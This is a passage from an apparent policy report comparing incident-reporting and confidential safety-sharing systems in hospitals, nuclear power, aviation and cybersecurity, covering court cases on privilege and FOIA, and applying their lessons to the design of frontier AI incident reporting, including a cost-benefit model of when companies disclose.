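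The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or other original records. It also does not cover information that a hospital collects or keeps separately from its evaluation system, even if the hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organisation. States can therefore still require reports, as long as hospitals meet those requirements with material that is not privileged. Cybersecurity law, by contrast, bars the use in court of a report that the law itself requires.

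Congress also used a different test from the committee's. Under the Act, the privilege depends on why a hospital prepared a document, regardless of how severe the event was. A hospital's analysis of a patient's death can therefore be privileged even if state law required the hospital to report the death itself.

### One document, two purposes

A test based on purpose is hard to apply when a document has two purposes. A nurse who writes up a patient's fall may be following a state rule that hospitals record such incidents and also providing the first record for the hospital's safety analysis. If the hospital keeps the only version in its evaluation system, a court has to decide whether an injured patient can see it.

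The Kentucky Supreme Court faced this question after Luvetta Goff died from complications of spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital in January 2011. A surgical nurse entered a report into the hospital's evaluation system the same day. Goff's estate sued three surgeons and asked for any incident reports. The surgeons replied that the only report was privileged. By then all the hospital's incident reports went straight into software run by its patient safety organisation, so there was no separate version to hand over.

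Justice Scott (2014), in *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, held that the federal privilege did not cover the information normally found in the incident investigation reports that Kentucky requires hospitals to keep. Scott reasoned that Congress had not meant to deprive states of records they require, and that a hospital could not make those records privileged by storing them only in its evaluation system. The trial judge should read the document privately and separate the ordinary incident information from anything privileged.

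Only three of the six justices who took part shared this reasoning, so it did not bind later courts. The two dissenters agreed that patients were entitled to records that state law requires, but thought those records should come from the hospital's ordinary files. They argued that hospitals would be less willing to take part in the protected system if judges could search it.

In 2016 HHS came down firmly against using the privilege to hide required records. It was concerned that some hospitals appeared to be keeping such records only in their evaluation systems and then refusing to disclose them. Others seemed to copy a required record into the system, destroy the original and claim that the copy was privileged. HHS worked through four situations involving a form that the law requires a hospital to keep:

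| Where the hospital keeps the form | What is privileged |
|---|---|
| Only outside the evaluation system | Nothing |
| Original outside, copy inside for the patient safety organisation | The copy, unless the original is lost or destroyed while the hospital still has to keep it |
| Only inside the evaluation system | Nothing, and HHS calls this a misuse of the system |
| Original outside, with an analysis inside that draws on it | The analysis, including the facts taken from the form |

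HHS concluded that a hospital should keep at least two sets of records. Where no outside duty applies, whether a record is privileged depends on why the hospital gathered it. Written accounts from staff who saw an accident can be privileged if the hospital gathers them solely for its patient safety organisation, but not if it gathers them to prepare for a lawsuit. A hospital that is unsure whether a regulator will want a record can put it in the evaluation system first. It can remove the record later if it has not yet reported it to the organisation, but the record then loses its privilege.

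The Kentucky court returned to the question that September in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (Keller, 2016), which took a position between the two sides in the Goff case. If a hospital proves that it has met its state record-keeping and reporting duties, the judge has no reason to look inside its evaluation system. If it cannot, the judge may read the contents privately and release whatever a required report would usually contain.

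### Florida's broader rule

Amendment 7 to Florida's constitution gives patients access to a hospital's records of "adverse medical incidents". Marie Charles's family asked for these records when they sued Southern Baptist Hospital for malpractice. According to Katten's *Florida Supreme Court Rules That Hospital Adverse Medical Incidents*, the hospital produced some but withheld others, mainly occurrence reports, because it had reported them to its patient safety organisation. The trial court ordered the hospital to hand them over, but an appeal court held that federal law protected reports that existed only in the evaluation system.

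On 31 January 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family. According to Justia's summary of *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), the court held that the federal Act did not override Amendment 7 and that a hospital could not shield documents through its "unilateral decision of where to place" them. The withheld reports did not qualify for the privilege because Florida law required hospitals to create and keep them, and the state constitution gave patients a right to see them.

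WUSF (2017) reported that two justices dissented because they thought the court should not have decided a case that the family and the hospital had already settled. The Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the ruling let a state override Congress's definition of protected material. The US Supreme Court declined on 2 October 2017, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

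The hospital's objection is stronger against the second reason than the first. Congress expressly preserved state duties to keep and report records, so a record that Florida requires fits the exclusion. A patient's right of access is different, because a state could use such a right to open almost any safety file. Amendment 7 covers errors that "could have caused" an injury as well as those that did, so it extends to many near misses, which are the events the Institute of Medicine most wanted hospitals to discuss freely.

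### How many hospitals take part

*Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a review by HHS's inspector general, found that more than half of general acute-care hospitals were working with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those considered it valuable. These figures come from a summary by CHPSO, a patient safety organisation for California hospitals, which has an interest in quoting them.

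The approval is encouraging but weak evidence that the system prevents injuries. Hospitals choose whether to join, and those that see no value in it are less likely to join or stay. Member hospitals may also value the legal protection as much as anything they learn. A fair test would compare injuries at similar hospitals inside and outside the system, or at the same hospitals before and after they joined.

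Hospitals do report, and the committee was right to worry about volume. CHPSO alone received 375,472 reports in 2019, about 31,000 a month, which is roughly three times what NASA now receives from all of American aviation.

Patients are still often harmed. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients experienced harm, and its later brief, *The PSO Program*, cites this figure in describing barriers to the programme's progress. The figure does not show that the programme has failed, since the rate might have been higher without it.

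### Whether injured patients can still get the facts

The main objection to the privilege comes from patients. Someone who was unconscious during an operation depends on the hospital's account of it, and the best account may be in a document that no court can order the hospital to produce.

Supporters of the Act reply that patients lose nothing they had before. The chairman of the Senate health committee said in 2005 that information already open to patients' lawyers "will remain available just as it is today". HHS was more guarded in the Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), writing that the original records remain available "in most instances". It was discussing what hospitals need for their reports to regulators, not what patients need for a lawsuit.

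A recent Kentucky case is a good test of this reply. In May 2022, Marietta Jones was in hospital with symptoms of liver disease when she fell while walking to the bathroom with one caregiver. Her illness had left her confused, and she doesn't remember the fall. The next day, staff found that her hip was broken. According to the trial judge, her medical record did not include where or how she fell.

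The hospital had two documents that did describe the incident, an 8-page incident report and a 40-page analysis of its causes, and it claimed privilege for both. The trial judge ordered it to hand over the report and the factual parts of the analysis. In December 2025 Justice Bisig (2025), in *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen*, held that Jones could have the report but no part of the analysis, because the Act makes no exception for facts in a privileged document, however much a patient needs them. Jones could still look for the facts in other ways, such as requesting other documents or questioning witnesses under oath.

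So Jones got an account of the fall, but only because Kentucky requires hospitals to track incidents. The hospital's safety director had sworn that the incident report, too, was prepared for a patient safety organisation. Without the state rule, that sworn statement would probably have made the report privileged, and Jones would have depended heavily on the memory of a caregiver who worked for the hospital she was suing. Even with the rule, she waited more than three and a half years for a final decision.

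The Goff case is a bigger problem for the reply. Her family could not use an ordinary incident report, because the hospital had stopped keeping any outside the protected system. They got the information only because the court ruled that the privilege did not cover it. In a state that did not require incident reports, a family like hers might get nothing. In a 2012 Illinois case that Scott discusses, a state regulator sought a pharmacy chain's reports of medication errors. Illinois did not require pharmacies to file such reports, and the court held that they were privileged.

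A legal duty also helps only if hospitals obey it. Maxwell's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* raised concerns that hospitals were not consistently following federal and state reporting requirements. A companion report found that hospitals failed to capture half of the events that harmed patients. Patients may have no incident report to request for those events, whatever the courts decide about privilege.

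Supporters have a better argument for protecting the analysis itself. If a hospital would never have written a candid study without the privilege, withholding it leaves the patient no worse off than before the Act. That is plausible for minor events but less convincing for the worst ones, because in the 1990s the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, already required them to analyze the causes of certain deaths and permanent injuries. Many hospitals would therefore have had to study those events anyway, though perhaps less frankly.

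## Nuclear power: an industry body beside the regulator

In the American nuclear industry, the main dispute over sharing safety information has been whether the public can read safety reports that the industry gives its regulator in confidence. The reports come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that plant operators founded in 1979 and fund.

### Why the operators founded INPO

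In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the crew had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned colleagues, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

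A presidential commission concluded that obeying government rules was not enough to make a plant safe, and recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence" (quoted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, a 1991 report by GAO, Congress's auditors). Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says the operators incorporated the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the commission published its final report, because their chief executives thought they could deal with both regulatory and plant problems better together than separately.

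### How INPO collects and circulates experience

INPO's analysts start with the event reports that operators must file with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects plants. They add interviews with plant staff, findings from site visits and information from equipment makers. They then look for patterns across events and work out how each one could have gone differently. An early ruling in the lawsuit over INPO's reports, the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project, Appellant v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), describes three kinds:

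- **Significant Event Reports** describe one safety event, its possible causes and its effects, with INPO's own criticism.
- **Significant Operating Experience Reports** follow up with deeper analysis and recommendations for plants in general.
- **Operation and Maintenance Reminders** cover smaller problems and how a plant solved them. The NRC may not require operators to report these problems at all.

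INPO sent the reports to its members, certain suppliers and foreign operators, and the NRC. Recipients could make up to ten copies for internal use but could not pass a report to anyone else without INPO's consent.

INPO also sends teams to evaluate each plant against standards above the legal minimum. In 1991, these evaluations took place about every 17 months. INPO cannot fine an operator or close a plant, so it relies on peer pressure.

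Insurance strengthens that pressure. GAO found that INPO gave its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored company that insures the utilities' property and the cost of replacement power after a shutdown. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney also points to the Price-Anderson Act, under which all reactor owners share the cost of a major accident once the plant's own insurance runs out, so a careless operator can cost every other operator money.

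Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, but E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that several start-ups are reluctant to join. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told the outlet that today's high levels of safety and reliability "are possible because of what INPO does". In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gives most of the credit to the utilities' staff. Regulation and equipment have also changed since 1979, so we can't tell from the industry's record how much of the improvement came from sharing.

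### One power loss, two reports

Operators have a separate legal duty to report to the NRC. It covers much more than accidents, including reactor shutdowns and departures from a plant's technical limits. Operators must telephone soon after a serious event, within an hour if they declare an emergency, and follow up with a written event report. The deadline for the written report was 30 days in 1987 and is now 60. In 1987 operators were filing about 2,500 of these reports a year, and the public could read all of them.

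In June 1989, poor drainage near a transformer caused an electrical fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. While trying to clear it, a maintenance crew connected a temporary cable in the wrong place. Two pumps that circulate water through the reactor lost power, and the operator shut the reactor down, as the NRC's rules required. Under the rules of the time, the two channels would carry different accounts:

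| | Operator's event report | INPO's Significant Event Report |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Due within 30 days | 27 September 1989 |
| Readers | The NRC and the public | Members, other approved recipients and the NRC, in confidence |
| Likely content | The fault, the misplaced cable, the lost pumps, the shutdown, the cause and the repairs | The same events, plus candid comments from staff, INPO's criticism of the maintenance and lessons for other plants |
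| Main use | Checking what the operator did | Preventing the same failure elsewhere |

The NRC can also publish an "information notice" when a problem at one plant may affect others. In December 1989 its staff saw a need for one about Brunswick. While drafting it, they learned that INPO had already warned the industry and was preparing another report on power losses at three plants, so they dropped the notice.

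The operators lost little, since INPO's warning had reached them more than two months before the NRC's staff took up the matter. The public could still read the operator's account of the event, but the NRC did not tell them that it thought other plants might have the same weakness. GAO found about 12 such decisions over two years in which the NRC issued about 90 notices a year. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had already covered the same issues.

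### The lawsuit over INPO's reports

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the NRC for INPO's reports. The Act gives anyone a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The NRC refused under Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information.

The two sides spent eight years arguing mainly over what "confidential" meant. Under a 1974 decision, *National Parks*, information was confidential if releasing it would probably either make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future or cause substantial competitive harm to whoever supplied it.

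The NRC did badly under that test in 1987. It conceded that it could compel production of the reports, by subpoena or as a condition of a plant's licence. It also admitted that the reports had given it no new basic data, although one of its officials said that they sometimes did. INPO's chief executive, Zack Pate, had written that INPO would give the NRC no more confidential documents if the agency released these reports. But INPO had not threatened to stop writing them or sending them to its members. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for a panel of the D.C. Circuit, found it plausible that publication would make INPO's analysis less candid, but she saw no evidence of this in the record, and the panel sent the case back for more evidence.

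In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. It kept the *National Parks* test for information that the law requires people to supply, but held that commercial information supplied voluntarily is confidential if its provider does not normally make such information public.

Writing for the majority, Judge Buckley reasoned that the government needs compelled information to stay reliable, but needs people who volunteer information to keep doing so. The majority called it "a matter of common sense" that they will probably stop if an agency breaks their confidence. The majority also wanted a simple rule that would save agencies and courts from years of argument over probable harm. The agency would still have to prove that the provider normally kept such information private.

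Ginsburg dissented, now writing for four judges. She objected that courts would no longer ask whether a provider's habit of secrecy was reasonable, so a company could make a category of information confidential by withholding it for long enough. She also thought officials would be tempted to accept whatever a company marked as confidential. She cited a case about animal tests and consumer complaints on silicone breast implants, which a manufacturer had voluntarily given to the Food and Drug Administration. A court had refused to keep these records secret under the old test. The new rule could well protect them, because a manufacturer would not customarily publish such material.

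### What the Supreme Court changed in 2019

For 27 years after that ruling, information that a company had to supply was harder to keep secret in the D.C. Circuit than information it volunteered. The Supreme Court removed most of the difference in a case about food stamps, in which the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, sought figures for how much individual grocery shops received through the programme.

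According to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The owner no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm, even for information the law required it to hand over. The Court left open whether information stays protected when the government gives no such assurance. Ginsburg, by then a Supreme Court justice, joined a partial dissent that would still have required some genuine harm.

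The decision weakens one argument for keeping reporting voluntary, because a mandatory report to a federal agency can now be kept about as secret as a voluntary one. A 2016 amendment to the Act separately limits withholding where an agency foresees no harm from release and no other law forbids release, but the court did not base its 2019 decision on that amendment.

For AI companies, the decision partly answers Meserole's question about when information they volunteer to federal agencies might become public. A company that tells NIST about an incident has a good claim to secrecy if the details are commercial, the company keeps them private, and NIST promises confidentiality. Its claim is weaker if it doesn't ask for that promise. Exemption 4 applies only to freedom of information requests, not to demands from Congress, a court or another agency.

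### Secrecy where the regulator could compel

Critical Mass objected more broadly that a regulator and an industry could agree to keep information from the public by making its supply voluntary. It alleged that the NRC had planned to greatly expand mandatory reporting, then dropped the plan when INPO offered to run a voluntary system and share the results. The D.C. Circuit replied that nothing in the Act requires an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. The ruling settles the legal question, but not whether a regulator should make such an agreement.

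Ginsburg argued in dissent that the reports, together with the NRC's response to them, would help people judge whether the NRC was doing its job. Regulators sometimes know about a danger but act slowly. In 1979 the NRC identified a potential problem at Davis-Besse and recommended an extra pump for the system that supplies water to the steam generators, but then gave the operator time to study alternatives. Equipment failures and operator errors disabled the whole system before anyone installed the pump.

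INPO's officials answered that publishing its evaluations would make plant staff less open and utilities more defensive. A utility that expected public criticism might aim only to meet the legal requirements, although the evaluations were meant to push it beyond them. The officials also feared that INPO would come to look like a second regulator.

This reply is reasonable, particularly for interviews with staff, but the lawsuit never properly tested it. In 1991 a panel asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. The full court set that decision aside and relied on common sense, so the NRC did not have to produce the testimony.

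The public event reports make the secrecy easier to defend. INPO's confidential analysis mostly concerns events that the operator has already had to disclose, so the public can see most of the facts, though not INPO's criticism and advice. The NRC also limits its use of INPO's work. From 1990 its inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations but could not take copies or base regulatory action on them. But the separation has not always been complete. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO had begun doing similar work.

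### Which of these conditions exist in AI

American reactors contain many similar valves, pumps and transformers, so a fault at one plant may well exist at others. AI developers' problems also overlap to a fair extent. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and Anthropic and Meta both had incidents through connections that the same testing partner had left open. But developers keep much of their training methods secret, so it is harder to tell whether one company's problem will appear in another's model.

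AI developers have less incentive to help a rival than nuclear operators do. A serious AI accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, and lead to restrictions on every developer. But a business that loses trust in one AI model can often switch to another within days, whereas a household in 1979 could not usually choose another electricity company. A developer may therefore even gain customers from a competitor's accident. AI also has no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act to make each developer pay for the others' failures.

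A larger difference is that the United States has no established regulator for frontier AI. The NRC licenses every nuclear plant, keeps inspectors on site and can compel operators to produce records, and no federal agency has comparable powers over frontier AI. INPO's confidential exchange also operated alongside 2,500 public event reports. Confidential exchanges among AI companies, such as the Frontier Model Forum's, have no equivalent public reports alongside them, because the new state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

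Competition also makes candour riskier for AI companies. Most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost no customers by telling another plant about a bad valve. Many nuclear operators now sell into competitive markets and INPO has survived, so competition alone does not necessarily destroy such a body. But electricity is the same whichever plant produces it, while AI companies compete on what their models can do. A rival may learn a good deal about those capabilities from an honest account of how a model got past its safeguards.

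## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nuclear operators file a public report, while INPO circulates a franker one in confidence. The other older industries also divide disclosure between channels, so this table of the eight cases gives each channel its own row. Denmark has a separate row because it combined a duty to report with strong protection.

| Channel | Recipient | Compulsory? | Trigger | Protection | Permitted uses | Public access | Do lessons return? |
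|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | No | None, but must fit one of three categories | Confidentiality terms, unpublished | Nine safety and security purposes | None | Yes, to members |
| AI: state and EU laws | State offices, EU AI Office, national authorities | Yes | Critical safety incident (US), serious incident (EU) | Confidentiality, but no bar on enforcement | Oversight and enforcement | Exempt in the US, possible on request in the EU | No duty to return them |
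| AI: Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face, the Commission, the public | No in California, unclear in the EU | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents | None | Unrestricted | Full access to published accounts | Yes, Anthropic checked its own records |
| AI: US federal practices | NIST, NSA and CISA | No | Control incident or near miss | None specific | No binding limit | Possible on request | Possible, not guaranteed |
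| Cybersecurity: 2015 Act | Companies and government | No | None, but must concern a cyber threat or defence | No lawsuits or antitrust claims over sharing | Cybersecurity and certain crimes | Exempt | Yes, often without context |
| Cybersecurity: CIRCIA | CISA | Yes, once the rule is final | Substantial incident or ransom payment | Report cannot be evidence in court | Warnings and response, with limits on regulators | Quarterly findings only | Yes, by law |
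| Aviation: NASA | NASA | No | Any safety concern short of an accident | No names, waiver of penalties | Safety, not FAA enforcement | De-identified database | Yes |
| Aviation: accident notices | NTSB | Yes | Accident or listed incident | None comparable | Investigation | Findings | Yes, through findings |
| Aviation: Denmark from 2001 | The regulator | Yes | Safety problem short of an accident | Confidentiality and immunity | Safety only | Anonymised annual summary | Yes |
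| Hospitals: safety organisations | Patient safety organisation | No | Any event that could improve care | Legal privilege | Improving care | None | Yes |
| Hospitals: state reports | State government | Yes, in many states | Mainly serious harm | No federal privilege | Oversight | Varies | Rarely, as of 2000 |
| Nuclear: INPO | INPO, its members and the NRC | No, but peers and insurers add pressure | Event with lessons for other plants | Confidentiality | Learning, not NRC action | None | Yes |
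| Nuclear: reports to the NRC | The NRC | Yes | Emergency, shutdown or departure from limits | None comparable | Oversight and enforcement | Full | Sometimes, through NRC notices |

### Patterns across the channels

Disclosing an incident rarely brings both protection for the discloser and a public account. The public can read full accounts of the Hugging Face breach and of events at nuclear plants, but the companies that disclosed them got little protection. NASA provides some protection and some publicity by publishing reports without names.

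Secrecy can also hide a recipient's mistakes. After the US air traffic controllers' strike of 1981, the FAA often cited a fall in reported near misses between aircraft as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group used the Freedom of Information Act to get the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions, and many had never reached the FAA's database (Moore 1987, *Aviation Safety*). The agency raised its totals from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, and acknowledged that near misses had been rising. If the original reports had been exempt from disclosure, the group could not have found the error this way.

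Reporting systems pass lessons back to the industry when someone is responsible for doing so. CIRCIA and the Danish system both make reporting compulsory, and both send warnings or analysis back to the industry. The state AI laws have an unusual combination of features: they keep reports from the public, let officials use them against the reporting company, and do not require anyone to warn other developers.

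The channels also differ in whom they protect. NASA and Denmark protect individual pilots and controllers, who fear losing a licence or a job. AI developers are companies, which fear lawsuits, rivals and losing customers. A promise not to punish an engineer would remove none of those fears, so aviation's results may not carry over to AI.

### The November 2025 study of nine industries

Wei and Heim compared a wider range of industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which they first released in November 2025. They collected 22 safety-critical industries from eleven earlier articles and kept nine that had well-documented reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From the research literature, they then drew seven dimensions for describing a reporting system:

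- **Policy goal:** learning or accountability
- **Actors:** who submits reports and who receives them
- **Type of incident:** safety, rights or security
- **Level of risk:** a hazard, a hazard exposed to the outside world, a near miss or actual harm
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or mandatory
- **Anonymity:** whether everyone who gets the information, only trusted people or nobody else knows who reported
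- **Action afterwards:** sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action

They used these dimensions to classify individual systems in seven of the industries. Reporting in workplaces and healthcare was too decentralised to classify this way. Of the 30 articles on AI incident reporting they also reviewed, only three covered all seven dimensions, and 18 did not discuss whether reporting should be mandatory.

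Much of what Wei and Heim found supports separating sharing from reporting. Systems that pursue both learning and accountability are rare because the two goals often call for opposite designs. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while agencies without regulatory power tend to run non-punitive ones for learning. Like the Frontier Model Forum, Wei and Heim describe sharing as an exchange among several parties and reporting as a one-way flow to an authority.

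But their framework is more complicated than a division into two. They treat enforcement as a separate dimension, so reporting can be voluntary, and they class NASA's system as reporting. They also list sharing among the things a recipient can do with a report, which makes it a later stage of the same process. Public disclosure is a third category, in which one organisation informs many. They found that reports of near misses and of actual harm often go through the same system.

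Separating what companies tell each other from what they tell governments also leaves out everyone else who notices incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* therefore favours combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users.

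The study has two weaknesses as a guide to AI. Wei and Heim chose industries with robust reporting systems, so they could learn less about why such systems fail. Their cases are also mostly American, as they acknowledge, so they did not examine Denmark, where a regulator successfully ran a mandatory system designed for learning.

### A simple model of the decision to share

Wei and Heim note that individuals and companies often give fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. A simple model shows when that fear would decide the matter. A company shares voluntarily when

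*B* > *C* + *pL*

where *B* is the benefit it expects from sharing, *C* is the cost of preparing the information, *p* is the probability that sharing leads to a penalty and *L* is the size of that penalty. The penalty includes damages and lost business as well as fines.

Suppose a company finds a weakness in its sandbox that other developers may also have. All the numbers in this example are invented:

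| | No use limitation | With a use limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (*B*) | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of preparation (*C*) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Probability of a penalty (*p*) | 5% | 1% |
| Size of the penalty (*L*) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected penalty (*pL*) | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Total cost (*C* + *pL*) | $1,050,000 | $250,000 |
| Decision | Stay silent | Share |

The use limitation changes the company's decision without removing all the risk, because it only has to bring the probability of a penalty below 1.75%, the point at which the costs equal the benefit. But if the company expected a benefit of only $40,000, it would stay silent even with no risk of a penalty, because preparing the information costs more than that.

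Now suppose the company's model has contributed to a death. If the company discloses this, it has a 50% chance of losing $100 million in damages and contracts, an expected loss of $50 million. A use limitation cuts the chance to 25%, because it stops regulators from using the report but does not stop the family from suing. If the company hides the event, there is a 25% chance that it comes out anyway, and the company then faces the full expected loss of $50 million.

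With the same benefit and preparation cost as before, hiding the event costs the company $12.5 million on average. Disclosing it costs $49.65 million, or $24.65 million with the use limitation. So the company stays silent with or without the limitation, which is the argument for making such reports mandatory.

A legal duty adds a fine, *F*, for concealment. If *q* is the chance of being found out, the company reports when

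*C* + *pL* − *B* < *q*($50 million + *F*)

With these numbers, the company reports only if the fine exceeds about $149 million, or about $49 million if the law also limits how regulators can use the report. If the fine is $1 million, the maximum for a first violation in the three states, the company reports only if it thinks its chance of being found out is above 97%, or above 48% with the limit on use.

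For the most damaging events, a duty to report and legal protection for reports work better together than alone. If a company loses the protection by hiding an event, a smaller fine is enough to make it report. CIRCIA works roughly this way.

The model assumes that the company already has the information, but fear of liability can also keep a company from producing it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Wei and Heim add that some companies deliberately keep fewer records. If a company never wrote an analysis, even a generous use limitation cannot make it available.

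A use limitation may also give a company less reason to be careful, because a regulator that cannot act on what it learns may find it harder to penalise carelessness. The model does not include this effect because it covers only the decision to disclose.

### Whether reporting duties discourage sharing

The Frontier Model Forum warns that organisations "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting requirements. The model supports the narrower claim that sharing carries more risk of a penalty when a company is unsure whether it has to report an event, since a message to competitors could later show that it should have. If the company has already reported the event to the authority, telling other developers adds little risk, because the authority knows about it.

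The best measurements are of what a reporting duty achieves rather than how it affects sharing. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. These results are more convincing than a simple before-and-after count because state laws differed. They suggest that a duty can reduce harm, and that companies may report only what the law requires.

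Denmark comes closest to a direct test of whether a duty to report makes people less willing to disclose. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003) defines the events to report as irregularities that may have affected safety without causing an accident or a formally defined "incident". Pilots therefore had to report many of the minor events that the Forum would leave to voluntary sharing, and their reports rose by more than 75%. Reporting stayed at the higher level, with 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and, according to Christensen, an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

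These figures are weaker evidence than they look, even apart from the protections that came with the duty, because they count reports to the regulator, not exchanges between airlines. The totals also depend on how the recipient keeps its records. When the FAA corrected its records, its totals rose by 66% for 1983 and 97% for 1984, increases about as large as the Danish one or larger, although pilots had reported nothing new.

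Danish reporting had fallen earlier, after the forced disclosure, and Dutch reporting fell after the prosecution. These falls show the effect of exposure and punishment more clearly, because neither followed a new duty to report. FlightGlobal's account of the Dutch case relies on the same air traffic agency as Moxon's, so it is not independent confirmation.

Some figures about companies are closer to the situation in AI, though they cover only who reports, not what changed as a result. The US railway regulator set up a voluntary, confidential reporting system that is modelled on NASA's and run by NASA. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. In terms of the model, the system offered companies protection but too little benefit. By contrast, one analysis they cite estimates that medical device manufacturers,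 who are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's main database.

Opinions are weaker evidence. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports, but the survey did not measure an actual change in reporting. British air traffic control has a mandatory scheme run by the regulator on top of non-punitive reporting, and Paylor (2007) found that most participants thought the arrangement worked well. A Eurocontrol official quoted by FlightGlobal blamed low reporting rates in Europe on a lack of legal protection. People's opinions can also reflect their interests. Eisenbraun records that in a 1979 evaluation of NASA's system, pilots' groups and other users described significant safety benefits, while the FAA, which wanted to narrow the immunity, was largely negative.

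The weakest evidence consists of predictions by interested parties without supporting figures, including the Forum's warning and Miller's objection to reporting near misses. These predictions may still be right, particularly about competitors. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the Biological Weapons Convention, where fear of exposing intellectual property contributed to under-reporting.

On balance, the evidence does not show that a reporting duty alone makes people disclose less. The evidence that punishment and public exposure have this effect is better. Most of this evidence concerns individuals reporting to an authority, so whether a duty makes companies share less with one another remains largely untested.

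For AI, the necessary measurements do not exist. The Forum's February 2026 progress update says members were sharing information during a year in which the EU's duty and then California's took effect. So the duties did not end the sharing, but without counts, outsiders cannot tell whether members shared less. The New York and Illinois laws will allow a before-and-after comparison from January 2027 if the Forum publishes how many warnings its members send. It will be harder to measure what happens to near misses because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, the AI industry has no widely adopted system for tracking them.

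## How to keep the two apart, and where near misses belong

Governments are designing these channels before anyone has measured how AI developers respond to them. The eight cases suggest seven design choices, each of which solves one problem but has a drawback. The cases do not settle whether the law should require companies to report near misses.

### Seven design choices

Sending reports to a body other than the regulator addresses distrust of the regulator. Pilots who would not report to the FAA reported to NASA, which could not punish them. Wei and Heim add that regulators may avoid asking for reports that would make the regulators themselves look bad, and that other bodies face less of this pressure. However, a body without regulatory powers cannot order anyone to fix anything. AI has no obvious equivalent of NASA, since the Frontier Model Forum belongs to the companies and CISA will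 enforce CIRCIA. CAISI may be the closest candidate because it does not regulate developers.

If there are two recipients, a company may send a report to the wrong one. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this by taking reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and passing each to the right agency. Before companies sent anything, a similar contact point for AI would have to tell them which protections applied.

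A use limitation lets a company report a mistake without the report being used as evidence against it. Its scope is hard to set. If it covers everything derived from a report, a regulator that learns of a fault this way may never be able to punish it. If it covers only the report, the regulator can read the report and then demand the logs behind it, and company lawyers will expect that. A safe harbour goes further by reducing the penalty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one for companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. Without such conditions, a careless company could avoid punishment simply by reporting its violation before the regulator found it.

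If the law protects the analysis of an incident but not the underlying facts, engineers can be frank and injured people still have evidence. In AI, the facts would include the agent's logs, the wording of its task and the times at which staff read each alert. The analysis would be the engineers' later explanation of why nobody found the forgotten key. This division disadvantages injured people more in AI than in hospitals. OpenAI's investigators had billions of agent actions to review, so someone who received only raw logs would have no practical way to find the relevant facts. The law should therefore also require a plain chronology that no company can claim as privileged. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, which matters because a company cannot hand over logs it has deleted.

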